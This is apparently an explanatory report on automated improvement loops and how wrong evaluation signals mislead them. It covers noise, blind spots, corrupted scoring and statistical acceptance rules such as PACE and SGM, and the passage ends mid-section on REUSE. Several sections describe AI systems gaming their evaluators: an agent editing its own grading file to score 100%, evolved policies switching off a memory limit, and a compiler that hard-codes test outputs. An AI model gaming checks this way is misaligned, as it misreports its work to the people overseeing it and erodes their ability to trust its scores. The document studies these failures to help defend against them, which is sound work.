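# Designing automated improvement systems to tolerate wrong evaluation signals: redundancy, audits and rollback

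## What is an automated improvement loop, and how can its evaluation signal be wrong?

An automated improvement loop repeatedly changes a system, scores the changed version, and keeps or discards it, without a person deciding each time. The system may be a computer program, a prompt, a model, or an agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it carry out tasks by itself. A loop can try thousands of changes while an engineer tries a handful, and nobody reads most of what it produces. The loop therefore relies on the score to tell better versions from worse ones. If the score is wrong, the loop can adopt a worse version or discard a better one, and later rounds build on the mistake.

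Engineers can limit the damage by requiring stronger evidence before adopting a change, scoring it with more than one measure, running checks hidden from the loop, or keeping the ability to restore an earlier version. Which of these helps depends a good deal on why the score was wrong.

### One round of a loop

The proposer, now usually a language model, generates changes to the system. The evaluator, which may be a test suite, a benchmark, a simulator or another model acting as judge, produces a score. This score is the evaluation signal, and it only estimates true performance, which is how good the system is at what its designers want. An acceptance rule then uses the scores to decide whether the candidate (the changed version) should replace the incumbent (the version now in use). The rule can adopt a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a false acceptance) or turn down one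 that is better (a false rejection).

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a convenient example because its parts are easy to tell apart. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of language models that improves an algorithm by editing its code, with continuous feedback from one or more evaluators. The user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program that solves the problem naively, and an evaluation function that scores every candidate (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. Mathematicians have used it to work on the kissing number, which is the maximum number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping, in a given number of dimensions. For this problem, the initial program might place a few spheres, and the evaluation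 function might count those that touch the central sphere without overlapping any others.

In each round, the system samples programs from a database and passes them to a language model, which writes a modification. The system compiles the new code and runs the evaluator on it. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. The evaluation runs in an isolated environment, and an accepted program joins the pool that later rounds sample from, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. The database also preserves some variety among programs so that the search does not narrow to a single idea. A run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The user mainly watches the best score so far and the program that earned it.

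The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to the agent that does the work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one coding agent, built from a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The loop changes the harness, the code that runs the model and gives it tools. In many systems the harness also scores the model and records the results. Each round picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The resulting child is tested on ten programming tasks from one of two public benchmarks, SWE-bench or Polyglot, and gets more tasks only if it does well.

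The system archives every child that compiles and can still edit code, however low its score. It uses the scores later, when it chooses parents. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot.

AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same whichever programs the loop accepts, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine an accepted agent can propose the next change. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. When this assumption fails, wrongly accepting an agent also lowers the quality of later proposals. The archive gives some protection because new agents don't replace old ones, and each agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

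The loop also uses the evaluation signal before the acceptance decision. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats reading logs as a separate stage, diagnosis, before proposal, evaluation and implementation. Wrong feedback at that stage leads the proposer to work on the wrong problem.

By late 2026 such loops were in regular industrial use and actively researched, though there seems to be no overall count of their users. Google DeepMind (2025) reported gains from AlphaEvolve in its data centres, chip design and AI training. The internal version had about 150 monthly users at the time of Bäuerle and colleagues' study, and Google Cloud has released the system to customers in private preview. Open-source counterparts include OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models improve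 agent harnesses, and the best of the nine models tested gained 16.6 points over the starting harness.

### Noise and lucky scores

For a single candidate, one can write the score as

score = true performance + bias + noise.

In this equation, noise averages out to zero over fresh measurements, while bias remains however often the evaluator repeats the same kind of test. The equation helps distinguish five kinds of error. Random noise and the selection of lucky scores both come from the noise term, so more measurement reduces them. Blind spots and reward hacking belong to the bias term, so a larger test of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The fifth kind is corruption of the scoring or its records, which makes the equation invalid because the loop no longer stores the number the evaluator would have measured.

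Scores vary randomly because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, or because the sample of tasks may happen to be easy. If a candidate has a true accuracy of 70% and the evaluator tries it on 100 random tasks, the standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Roughly a third of such scores will be off by more than that. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine first screens agents on ten tasks. With that few tasks, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 13 points, so the screen can do little more than catch agents that no longer work.

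Noise does more harm once a loop starts choosing among scores. Suppose a loop generates twenty candidates, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator scores each one on its own random sample of 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 8.6 points here. The highest-scoring candidate will therefore score about 78.6% on average, although it is no better than the other nineteen.

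None of the twenty measurements is faulty. Each is an unbiased estimate of 70%, and the bias comes from picking the highest. A candidate that someone had singled out in advance would score 76% or more only about one time in nine. Among twenty, at least one does so about nine times in ten. Longer searches make the problem worse, though slowly: with 200 candidates the winner's excess is roughly 12 points. Larger samples help. With 400 tasks per candidate the excess for twenty candidates falls to about 4.3 points. It is also possible to score the winner again on fresh tasks, where its expected score drops back to 70%. (Statistical corrections for lucky scores belong with the question of when to accept a gain.)

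A lucky score can also do harm after the loop has accepted it. Suppose the loop stores 78.6% as the incumbent's score, and the next candidate has a true accuracy of 75%, five points above the incumbent's true accuracy. On 100 tasks, the candidate beats the stored score only about one time in five, so the loop wrongly rejects it about four times in five.

The calculation assumes a separate sample of tasks for each candidate. Many loops instead give every candidate the same tasks, so part of the luck is shared and cancels when the loop compares scores. However, reusing tasks can lead the search to fit those particular tasks.

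Bäuerle and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve, an automated improvement loop, can get stuck in unproductive stretches where the score rises slowly by luck. One mathematician in their study said of a promising result, "I can't tell if this was just a lucky configuration".

### Blind spots

A blind spot is something that matters to the designers but is missing from the score. Blind spots are normal, even when designers are careful. Bäuerle and colleagues found that experts typically came to AlphaEvolve with a clear mathematical objective, but recognized many of the constraints they cared about only when they saw the first results.

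*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from secure programming. The researchers evolved harnesses for coding agents and measured whether the agents' code passed its functional tests and whether it withstood a known attack. In one comparison, they ran an earlier method, Meta-Harness, using only functional results to guide the search. On BaxBench, a benchmark in which agents write complete web back ends, the functional pass rate on the tasks used for the search rose from 60.7% to 71.4%, but the security rate on held-out tasks fell from 46.4% to 39.3%.

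That fall is two tasks out of 28, so it is weak evidence that such a loop damages security in general. But the loop had no security score, so it could not have detected the fall even with more tasks or more functional tests.

If the evaluation signal simply omits a quality, that quality may improve by accident, get worse, or stay the same. The problem is more serious when sacrificing that quality is the easiest way to raise the score.

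### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a fault in the evaluator instead of doing the task better. The proposer does not have to intend this. A search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the high scorers will keep any exploit it finds, and a language model that writes code can find quite inventive ones by accident.

Bäuerle and colleagues followed eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". An evaluator that relied on the length of such a list would be using a number that the candidate controlled. This exploit does not require editing the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot do.

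The AlphaEvolve team had anticipated some of this and included a critique agent, a language model prompted with a list of known patterns of reward hacking. Before a run starts, the agent examines the experiment's set-up and warns the user about weaknesses. The mathematicians found it helpful, and Bäuerle and colleagues judge it effective at identifying common hacks in advance. Hacks were still common once the search was under way, and one user remarked that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study is qualitative and doesn't report what share of hacks the agent caught. This partial success is about what one would expect, because the agent checks the set-up for known faults before the search writes thousands of new programs.

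A case from computer engineering shows how large the resulting error can be. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a memory called the KV cache. The cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers write eviction policies, which are rules for which entries to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies and tested the results on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, with the instruction to discard 88% of the cache. Two runs in a set of four produced policies that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its cache intact.

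The near-tie looked suspicious, so the team inspected what the policies kept and found that both kept everything. A small edit to the selection step had switched eviction off, and the evaluator graded the model's answers without counting the retained entries. After the team repaired that step, the same two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best policy from the wider project reached 84.6, and the hand-designed alternatives ranged from 42.2 to 70.6. Both policies had looked successful, but one was average and the other was worse than anything in the comparison. The missing count was at first a blind spot, and it led to reward hacking when the search found that ignoring the memory limit raised the score. Scoring the policies on more of RULER would not have exposed the problem, since a full cache does well on all of it. Poudel and colleagues instead made the evaluator check the count and reject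 any output that broke the limit as invalid, rather than give it a low score.

A false acceptance can make a search lose a good program, as happened in a longer run in the same project. At round 1,073, the search held a genuine policy that scored 90.7 in a slightly milder test, within about half a point of the project's best. By round 1,264, a program with the same fault as before had replaced it as the run's best, with a score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the genuine policy. This time the change was in code that the researchers had marked as off limits, a restriction OpenEvolve did not enforce. Poudel and colleagues went back to the earlier program and reported it as the run's result.

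Yu and colleagues tested a variant of their system that let the proposer read the grader's raw error output and accepted any revised harness whose functional pass rate did not fall. On the search set of thirty tasks from a benchmark of secure code completion, the variant scored 100% for function and security together, up from 46.7% for the starting harness. Yet when Yu and colleagues read through what the winning harness had done, they found that its code was not secure, even though the evaluator had run real tests and real attacks. They attribute the failure to the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks that the proposer was trying to pass.

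They saw a milder version when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same benchmark. Several of its agents had the search set's typical bugs written into them. One assumed that every task involved the same kind of memory error in the same kind of routine. Security rose by 20 points over the starting harness on the search set but did not rise at all on unfamiliar types of crash. Rerunning the thirty search tasks would only have confirmed the gain. Some of this error would shrink with enough fresh tasks, but a loop that keeps reusing the same thirty never gets any.

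### Corruption of the scoring or its records

The remaining kind of error occurs when something alters the evaluator, or alters the score before it is stored. This can happen without any exploit. Yu and colleagues report that tasks sometimes failed because a software image did not download or an overloaded processor caused a timeout. They excluded those tasks from the affected run. A loop that recorded them as failures would lower candidates' scores because of faults in its own infrastructure. Google Cloud's documentation describes a related precaution, in which the database rejects a score unless the evaluator returns it with the token it received for that program.

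A candidate that can write to the files that score it can corrupt its own evaluation in ways that look deliberate. Yu and colleagues tested this by removing their usual protections. The agent went directly to the grading file and altered it, and the run then scored 100% on every measure. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the altered grader can mark all of them as successful. The discussion of audits considers how often this happens in ordinary runs.

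Yu and colleagues normally run each evaluation in an isolated container without network access and restore the scoring files after every edit by the proposer. These protections blocked reward hacking through the grader, but the other variant reached its 100/100/100 by reward hacking while they were in place.

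## How wrong can the signal be before the system stops improving?

An improvement loop can make progress with an evaluator that is often wrong. How much error it can tolerate depends mostly on how it uses the evaluator's verdicts and on whether the search can learn to trigger the evaluator's mistakes.

For an evaluator that passes or fails each candidate, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad candidates it passes. Youden's index is J = TPR − FPR. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. One that decides by tossing a coin passes good and bad candidates equally often, so its J is 0, and one that passes bad candidates more often than good ones has a negative J.

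### Random errors during training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what J implies for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a language model answers each question several times, a program marks every answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the answers marked right more likely. This is an improvement loop in which each change is a small adjustment to the model's weights.

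Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to some question. A good answer earns a mark of 1 with probability TPR and a bad answer earns it with probability FPR, so good answers score higher by J on average. The algorithm that Rad and colleagues studied, GRPO, compares each mark with the average for the same question and divides by the standard deviation of the marks, σ. A good answer's advantage is therefore J/σ, and p changes at the rate

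dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives both good and bad answers, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, training has no systematic direction and the model drifts. If J is negative, training reinforces bad answers until they take over, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. The size of J mainly affects speed: halving it roughly doubles the training needed. The equation also shows that a model which never answers correctly (p = 1) cannot start learning, because there is nothing to reinforce.

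To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were as follows:

| J | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
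| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The theory also predicts that every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, but these runs were too short to show that.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because σ depends on the type of error. When 87% of answers are bad, an evaluator that never passes a bad answer gives few marks of 1, and σ is about 0.19. An evaluator that passes 70% of bad answers has a σ of about 0.44, so the same J moves the model less than half as fast. (Late in training, when most answers are right, the equation favours the evaluator with false positives, but these runs never got that far.)

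Other experiments also show considerable tolerance for random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best average test reward only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each setting used a single random seed. The tolerance varies by model, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped (J = 0.4).

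Rad and colleagues' result depends on assumptions that may not hold in other systems. Their experiments used independent errors at fixed rates, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty is common in practice and makes training settle at a level that depends on J, so noise then lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

### Adopting changes one at a time

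Training adds up thousands of small adjustments, so many of the wrong ones cancel out. Many improvement loops instead replace the whole current version with a single candidate, so their progress depends on how many accepted candidates are real improvements.

Suppose 5% of proposals are real improvements, and the evaluator passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Its J, the difference between those two pass rates, is 0.7, which would be more than high enough for training. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are real improvements and 40 of them pass. Of the other 950, 95 pass. The loop therefore accepts 135 changes, of which only about 30% are improvements.

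If b is the share of proposals that are real improvements, the share among accepted changes is

b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

Two evaluators with the same J can differ greatly here in the share of their accepted changes that are improvements. One that passes 70% of improvements and nothing else has a J of 0.7, and every change it accepts is an improvement. One that passes all improvements and 30% of other changes also has a J of 0.7, but only 15% of the changes it accepts are improvements.

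In the original example, bad proposals outnumber good ones by 19 to 1, so the false-positive rate matters most. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the share of accepted proposals that are real improvements from 30% to 81%, while raising the true-positive rate from 80% to 100% raises that share only to 34%. The share also falls as the loop uses up the easy improvements. If only 1% of proposals are improvements, it drops to about 7% with the original evaluator.

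A loop that accepts 95 mistakes for every 40 improvements can still make the system better on average, as long as the average mistake lowers performance by less than 42% of what the average improvement adds. Many of the mistakes probably have no effect. But nobody can tell from the loop's own scores whether the system is improving, because a benchmark score can rise in every round while true performance falls (the proof is in the discussion of when safeguards are justified).

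### A leaky test suite

Real test suites don't make independent random errors, because a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once passes it every time, and training rewards it every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects a model, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed before the data existed.

In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP benchmark under two reward rules, with the same random seeds and amount of computing for each. One rule rewarded answers that passed the original tests, about three per task, while the other required answers to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task from the stricter MBPP+. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps under each rule, then repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models.

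The weak tests did little measurable harm to the main model. On held-out tasks, the runs with strict tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any gap under 1.5 points. But during training, the runs with weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward, almost none of which reflected better programming.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 answers from the main model that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the strict ones. About 48% contained real bugs (uncertainty range 36% to 61%), compared with 45% and 63% for the other two models. Many of the remaining answers failed for other reasons, such as a strict test that rejected correct code. This part of the study was exploratory, and the estimate for the main model fell from 69% to 48% as Zhang identified more such cases.

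The bugs were concentrated in tasks that Zhang could identify before training. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the strict ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of reward that later went to false positives. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2% on the others, a difference that an average over all tasks hides.

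Zhang explains the lack of damage by arguing that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs in most of the recurring cases, and the share of reward going to false positives did not grow over 400 steps. It did not grow over 800 steps in the DeepSeek and Llama models either, although a moderate rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The result also fits the theory, because a suite that accepts too many programs still has a positive J if it accepts correct programs at a higher rate than incorrect ones. This evidence comes from small models and short tasks.

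The reassuring average is also taken over a trained model's behaviour. A loop that keeps the programs themselves, as AlphaEvolve does, lacks that protection because a buggy program that passes evaluation enters the pool with its bug.

### Why optimization makes an evaluator worse

An evaluator's error rate on ordinary candidates poorly predicts its error rate on candidates that a long search has selected. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

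Part of the effect comes from selecting candidates that scored well by luck. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of a candidate's lead that is real is, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores ten points above average is about five points better than average in true quality. Stronger selection still raises true quality in this model.

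Their experiments found something worse. They trained reward models, which are models that predict human preferences, and used them to choose or train a language model's answers. Because human judgements are expensive, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the humans and supplied the training labels. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. When the reward model picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

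R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting point at d = α/β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. More training data for the reward model improved the gold score and reduced the over-optimization. The models are now old, but the pattern remains a starting point for theory: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) asks how far one should let a model move, given the number of human comparisons behind its reward model.

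Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of failure to strong optimization pushing a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. On such outputs, superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic, using an evaluator whose only fault, planted deliberately, was that it also passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, still reasoned mostly correctly, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that this model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless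 evaluator.

This evaluator passed every correct answer, so its J could not be negative. Rad and colleagues' theory would therefore predict learning, or at worst drift. The theory fails here because the evaluator's errors depended on what the model wrote, so training could reinforce whatever triggered them.

In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the evaluator passed wrong answers that were close to the right one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, after which almost every answer earned the same reward. When they restricted the fault to near misses on one side of the right answer, the initial error rate was lower but the final result was worse. Ranking the two faults by their error rates before training would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

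The results probably differ from those in Zhang's study because a single word is an easy trick to learn and repeat on every question, while Zhang's buggy programs had much less in common. In the largest recurring case, all 55 programs were different.

Long programming tasks give a search more room to find something exploitable. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the held-out tests, which combined those features. All the agents came close to a full score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores were often much lower. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size predicted the gap only loosely.

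In one run, the search for a C compiler produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line program that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored outputs without compiling anything. The search selected this program over the real compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the held-out ones.

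More searching did not reliably close the gaps, and in several settings it widened them. An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found the same trend in GPU code optimization, where the gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, which is too broad. Deliberate exploits were rare, and a more common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. Many of these gaps are better described as failures that the visible tests didn't check for. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on an SQL database from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

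### Measuring errors on selected candidates

A designer therefore needs to know the evaluator's error rates on the candidates that the search selects. One way is to draw a random sample of accepted changes and judge them by a slower and stricter method, such as a much larger test suite or an expert's reading. In the earlier example, a sample of 100 would contain about 30 real improvements, with a standard error of 4.6 points. That is enough to show that most accepted changes are not improvements. (Whether a second check on every candidate repays its cost is a separate question.)

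The designer cannot calculate J from a sample of accepted changes alone, because J also depends on the proposals the evaluator rejected. In the example, only 10 of the 865 rejected proposals are real improvements, so a precise estimate of the true-positive rate needs a much larger sample. The share of real improvements among accepted changes is easier to measure and more useful for a loop that adopts changes one at a time.

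These measurements go out of date as the search proceeds. Gupta and Joshi describe an evaluator, working without reference answers, that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models but 83% from stronger ones. They recommend measuring error rates on a model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A loop that runs for weeks probably needs checks in between, with results broken down by type of task so that the average doesn't hide a few tests that let wrong answers through. Someone also has to read the cases where the two checks disagree, because Zhang could confirm a real bug in only about half of those cases for the main model.

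## When is a measured gain good enough to accept?

Many improvement loops keep a change whenever the score rises. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule near-universal among agents that rewrite their own prompts, skills or code. The rule accepts many changes that scored higher only by luck. A stricter rule requires a gain that luck would rarely produce, or a second gain on tasks the search has never used, but it usually needs more evaluations and rejects some real improvements.

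### Keeping every rise

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the evaluator tries both on 40 tasks. Their results differ on ten tasks, each equally likely to favour either version, so the candidate comes out ahead about 38% of the time. If the proposer submits 100 such candidates and the evaluator scores both versions afresh each time, a loop that accepts every candidate that comes out ahead will adopt about 38 changes that bring no improvement.

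A researcher who tried 100 useless drugs on small groups of patients, and reported as effective every drug whose patients did slightly better, would make the same mistake. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem, and they usually correct for it by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

Reusing the same tasks adds a further problem. If a change happens to suit those 40 tasks, the loop keeps it, the proposer builds on it, and the evaluator then scores the next candidate on tasks that helped shape it. An ordinary significance test's stated error rate holds only if the candidate was chosen without using the test data. Correcting for the number of tests does not restore that error rate once the search has used the data.

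Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much scores vary by chance. They tested two published methods in which an agent writes notes about finished tasks and consults them later, running each three times on web-browsing benchmarks. Even without notes, the agent's best and worst runs on one set of 180 tasks were 4.4 points apart. With ReasoningBank, one of the two methods, the gap was 7.8 points. Across all the benchmarks, adding notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons.

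ReasoningBank raised the average score on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance in three runs. The benchmark lists many of its easier tasks first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the average score by 4.5 points.

These agents store their notes without testing whether they help, so the study does not directly measure the rule of keeping any change that raises the score. But it shows that scores on 180 tasks can differ by four points with no change to the agent. It also shows how an untested change can spread. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated travel distances with a formula for the distance between two points on a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent stored the method. The earlier the method entered the memory, the more often the agent used it on later tasks.

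### PACE: betting on the tasks where two versions differ

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) is a stricter acceptance rule for any loop that can run both versions on the same tasks. The evaluator ignores tasks that both versions pass or both fail, because they don't show which is better. Each remaining task counts as a win or a loss for the candidate.

The rule then treats the results as a betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fixed fraction λ of its current wealth on the candidate winning each task. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the designer will tolerate. If the tasks run out first, the loop rejects the candidate.

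If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. With α = 0.05 the target is 20, and the chance of ever reaching it is at most one in twenty, since otherwise the expected wealth would exceed 1 (Ville's inequality). This bound covers the whole game, so the evaluator can check after each task and stop early. Checking an ordinary significance test after every task would produce far too many false positives.

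ZayxShawn sets λ at 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1, which is not enough, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, which is. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, and a candidate with two losses needs eleven.

A candidate that wins only slightly more often than it loses will usually fail, however many tasks the evaluator runs. If it wins a share q of the tasks on which the versions differ, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

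q × ln 1.5 + (1 − q) × ln 0.5

per differing task. This is positive only if q is above about 63%. Suppose two versions differ on a fifth of all tasks. A candidate that wins 75% of those is ten points better overall, and typically reaches the target after about 23 differing tasks, or 115 tasks in all. A candidate that wins 60% is four points better, which many designers would be glad to have, but its wealth tends to shrink. A smaller bet of 0.2 would let it through after roughly 750 tasks. The designer therefore needs some idea of how large the real gains will be before choosing the bet.

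ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another model proposed edits to their prompts, and the loop scored each edit on 40 school mathematics problems. ZayxShawn then checked every accepted edit on 120 other problems, and counted the edit as false if accuracy on these problems did not rise.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the one large improvement among many noisy edits. A simple rule that accepted every edit that raised the measured score made about three acceptances per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the simple rule gained 54, but the simple rule's results varied so much over five runs that the difference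 could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. The simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, at least 72% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run, and accuracy stayed about where it started.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments. The main benefit therefore seems to come from testing each candidate properly, and the betting mostly saves evaluations. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule because it stopped early. The experiments cover only prompt edits and small models from one family, with three to five runs per setting.

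PACE limits the error rate for each candidate, not for the whole run. If a loop tests 200 worthless candidates at a 5% error rate, it may accept about ten. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) adds that the 5% limit holds for one fixed candidate on fresh tasks, whereas ZayxShawn's loop used the same 40 problems throughout. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats the effect of reusing problems as an empirical question.

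The winner's-curse paper also describes a simple precaution called select-then-confirm. The loop picks the best candidate on one half of its tasks and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. As long as the second half is still fresh, this removes the lucky excess in the winner's score, which the earlier calculation put at 8.6 points for twenty candidates. The second half is no longer fresh once the loop has reused it for enough rounds.

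### Statistical Gödel Machines: fresh data and a budget for the run

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of accepting even one change that isn't a real improvement in the whole run. They revised the method, SGM, and its experiments in 2026.

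The proposer can freely use development data, the tasks set aside for the search. When it has a promising candidate, the loop freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, and opens a numbered confirmation test. Before any results come in, the loop reserves part of an error budget for that test. It then compares the two versions on fresh tasks and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share of the budget, because otherwise the loop could keep resetting the budget and testing until something passed.

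If δ is the error budget for the run, one valid share for test number k is

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

These shares add up to no more than δ, however many tests the loop runs. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, so it stays below 5% even if the tests depend on one another. With the same bet of 0.5, PACE's betting game would then require ten straight wins on the first test instead of eight, twelve on the second and nineteen on the tenth.

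Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a small problem in which they knew the true value of every version. The loop chose how finely a program should divide an interval when computing integrals, and each version's score was the share of 36 functions it integrated accurately enough. They compared SGM with a simple rule that accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks. SGM used those eight tasks for screening, then ran up to 1,024 paired comparisons to confirm the gain. The team ran 2,000 searches of 40 rounds under each rule.

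With the looser accuracy requirement, 76.5% of searches under the simple rule accepted at least one change that was not an improvement, compared with none under SGM. All of those searches accepted at least one harmful change. But SGM raised the final score only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. With the stricter requirement, neither rule made any false acceptances and both ended at 61.0%, but SGM used 3.2 times as many evaluations.

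They also ran a short loop that trained an image classifier. The first candidate beat its parent by 11.7 points on development images and 11.9 on confirmation images, so the loop adopted it. The next candidate gained 0.43 points on the development images. On 25,000 confirmation draws, it corrected 401 of its parent's errors but made 405 new ones, and the loop rejected it.

The "fresh" samples in both tests were drawn at random from the same pool of 49,968 images. Wu and colleagues prove that this is valid, even if some images have appeared in earlier tests, as long as each draw is new and the candidate is fixed beforehand. The guarantee then covers accuracy only on that pool. For a loop with a benchmark of only a few hundred tasks, accuracy on the benchmark can differ greatly from accuracy on other tasks.

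### REUSE: returning only the decision

Many loops have one benchmark and no supply of new tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that lets a loop test every candidate on the same evaluation set. The proposer receives no scores or per-task results from that set and is told only which candidate the loop accepted, if any.

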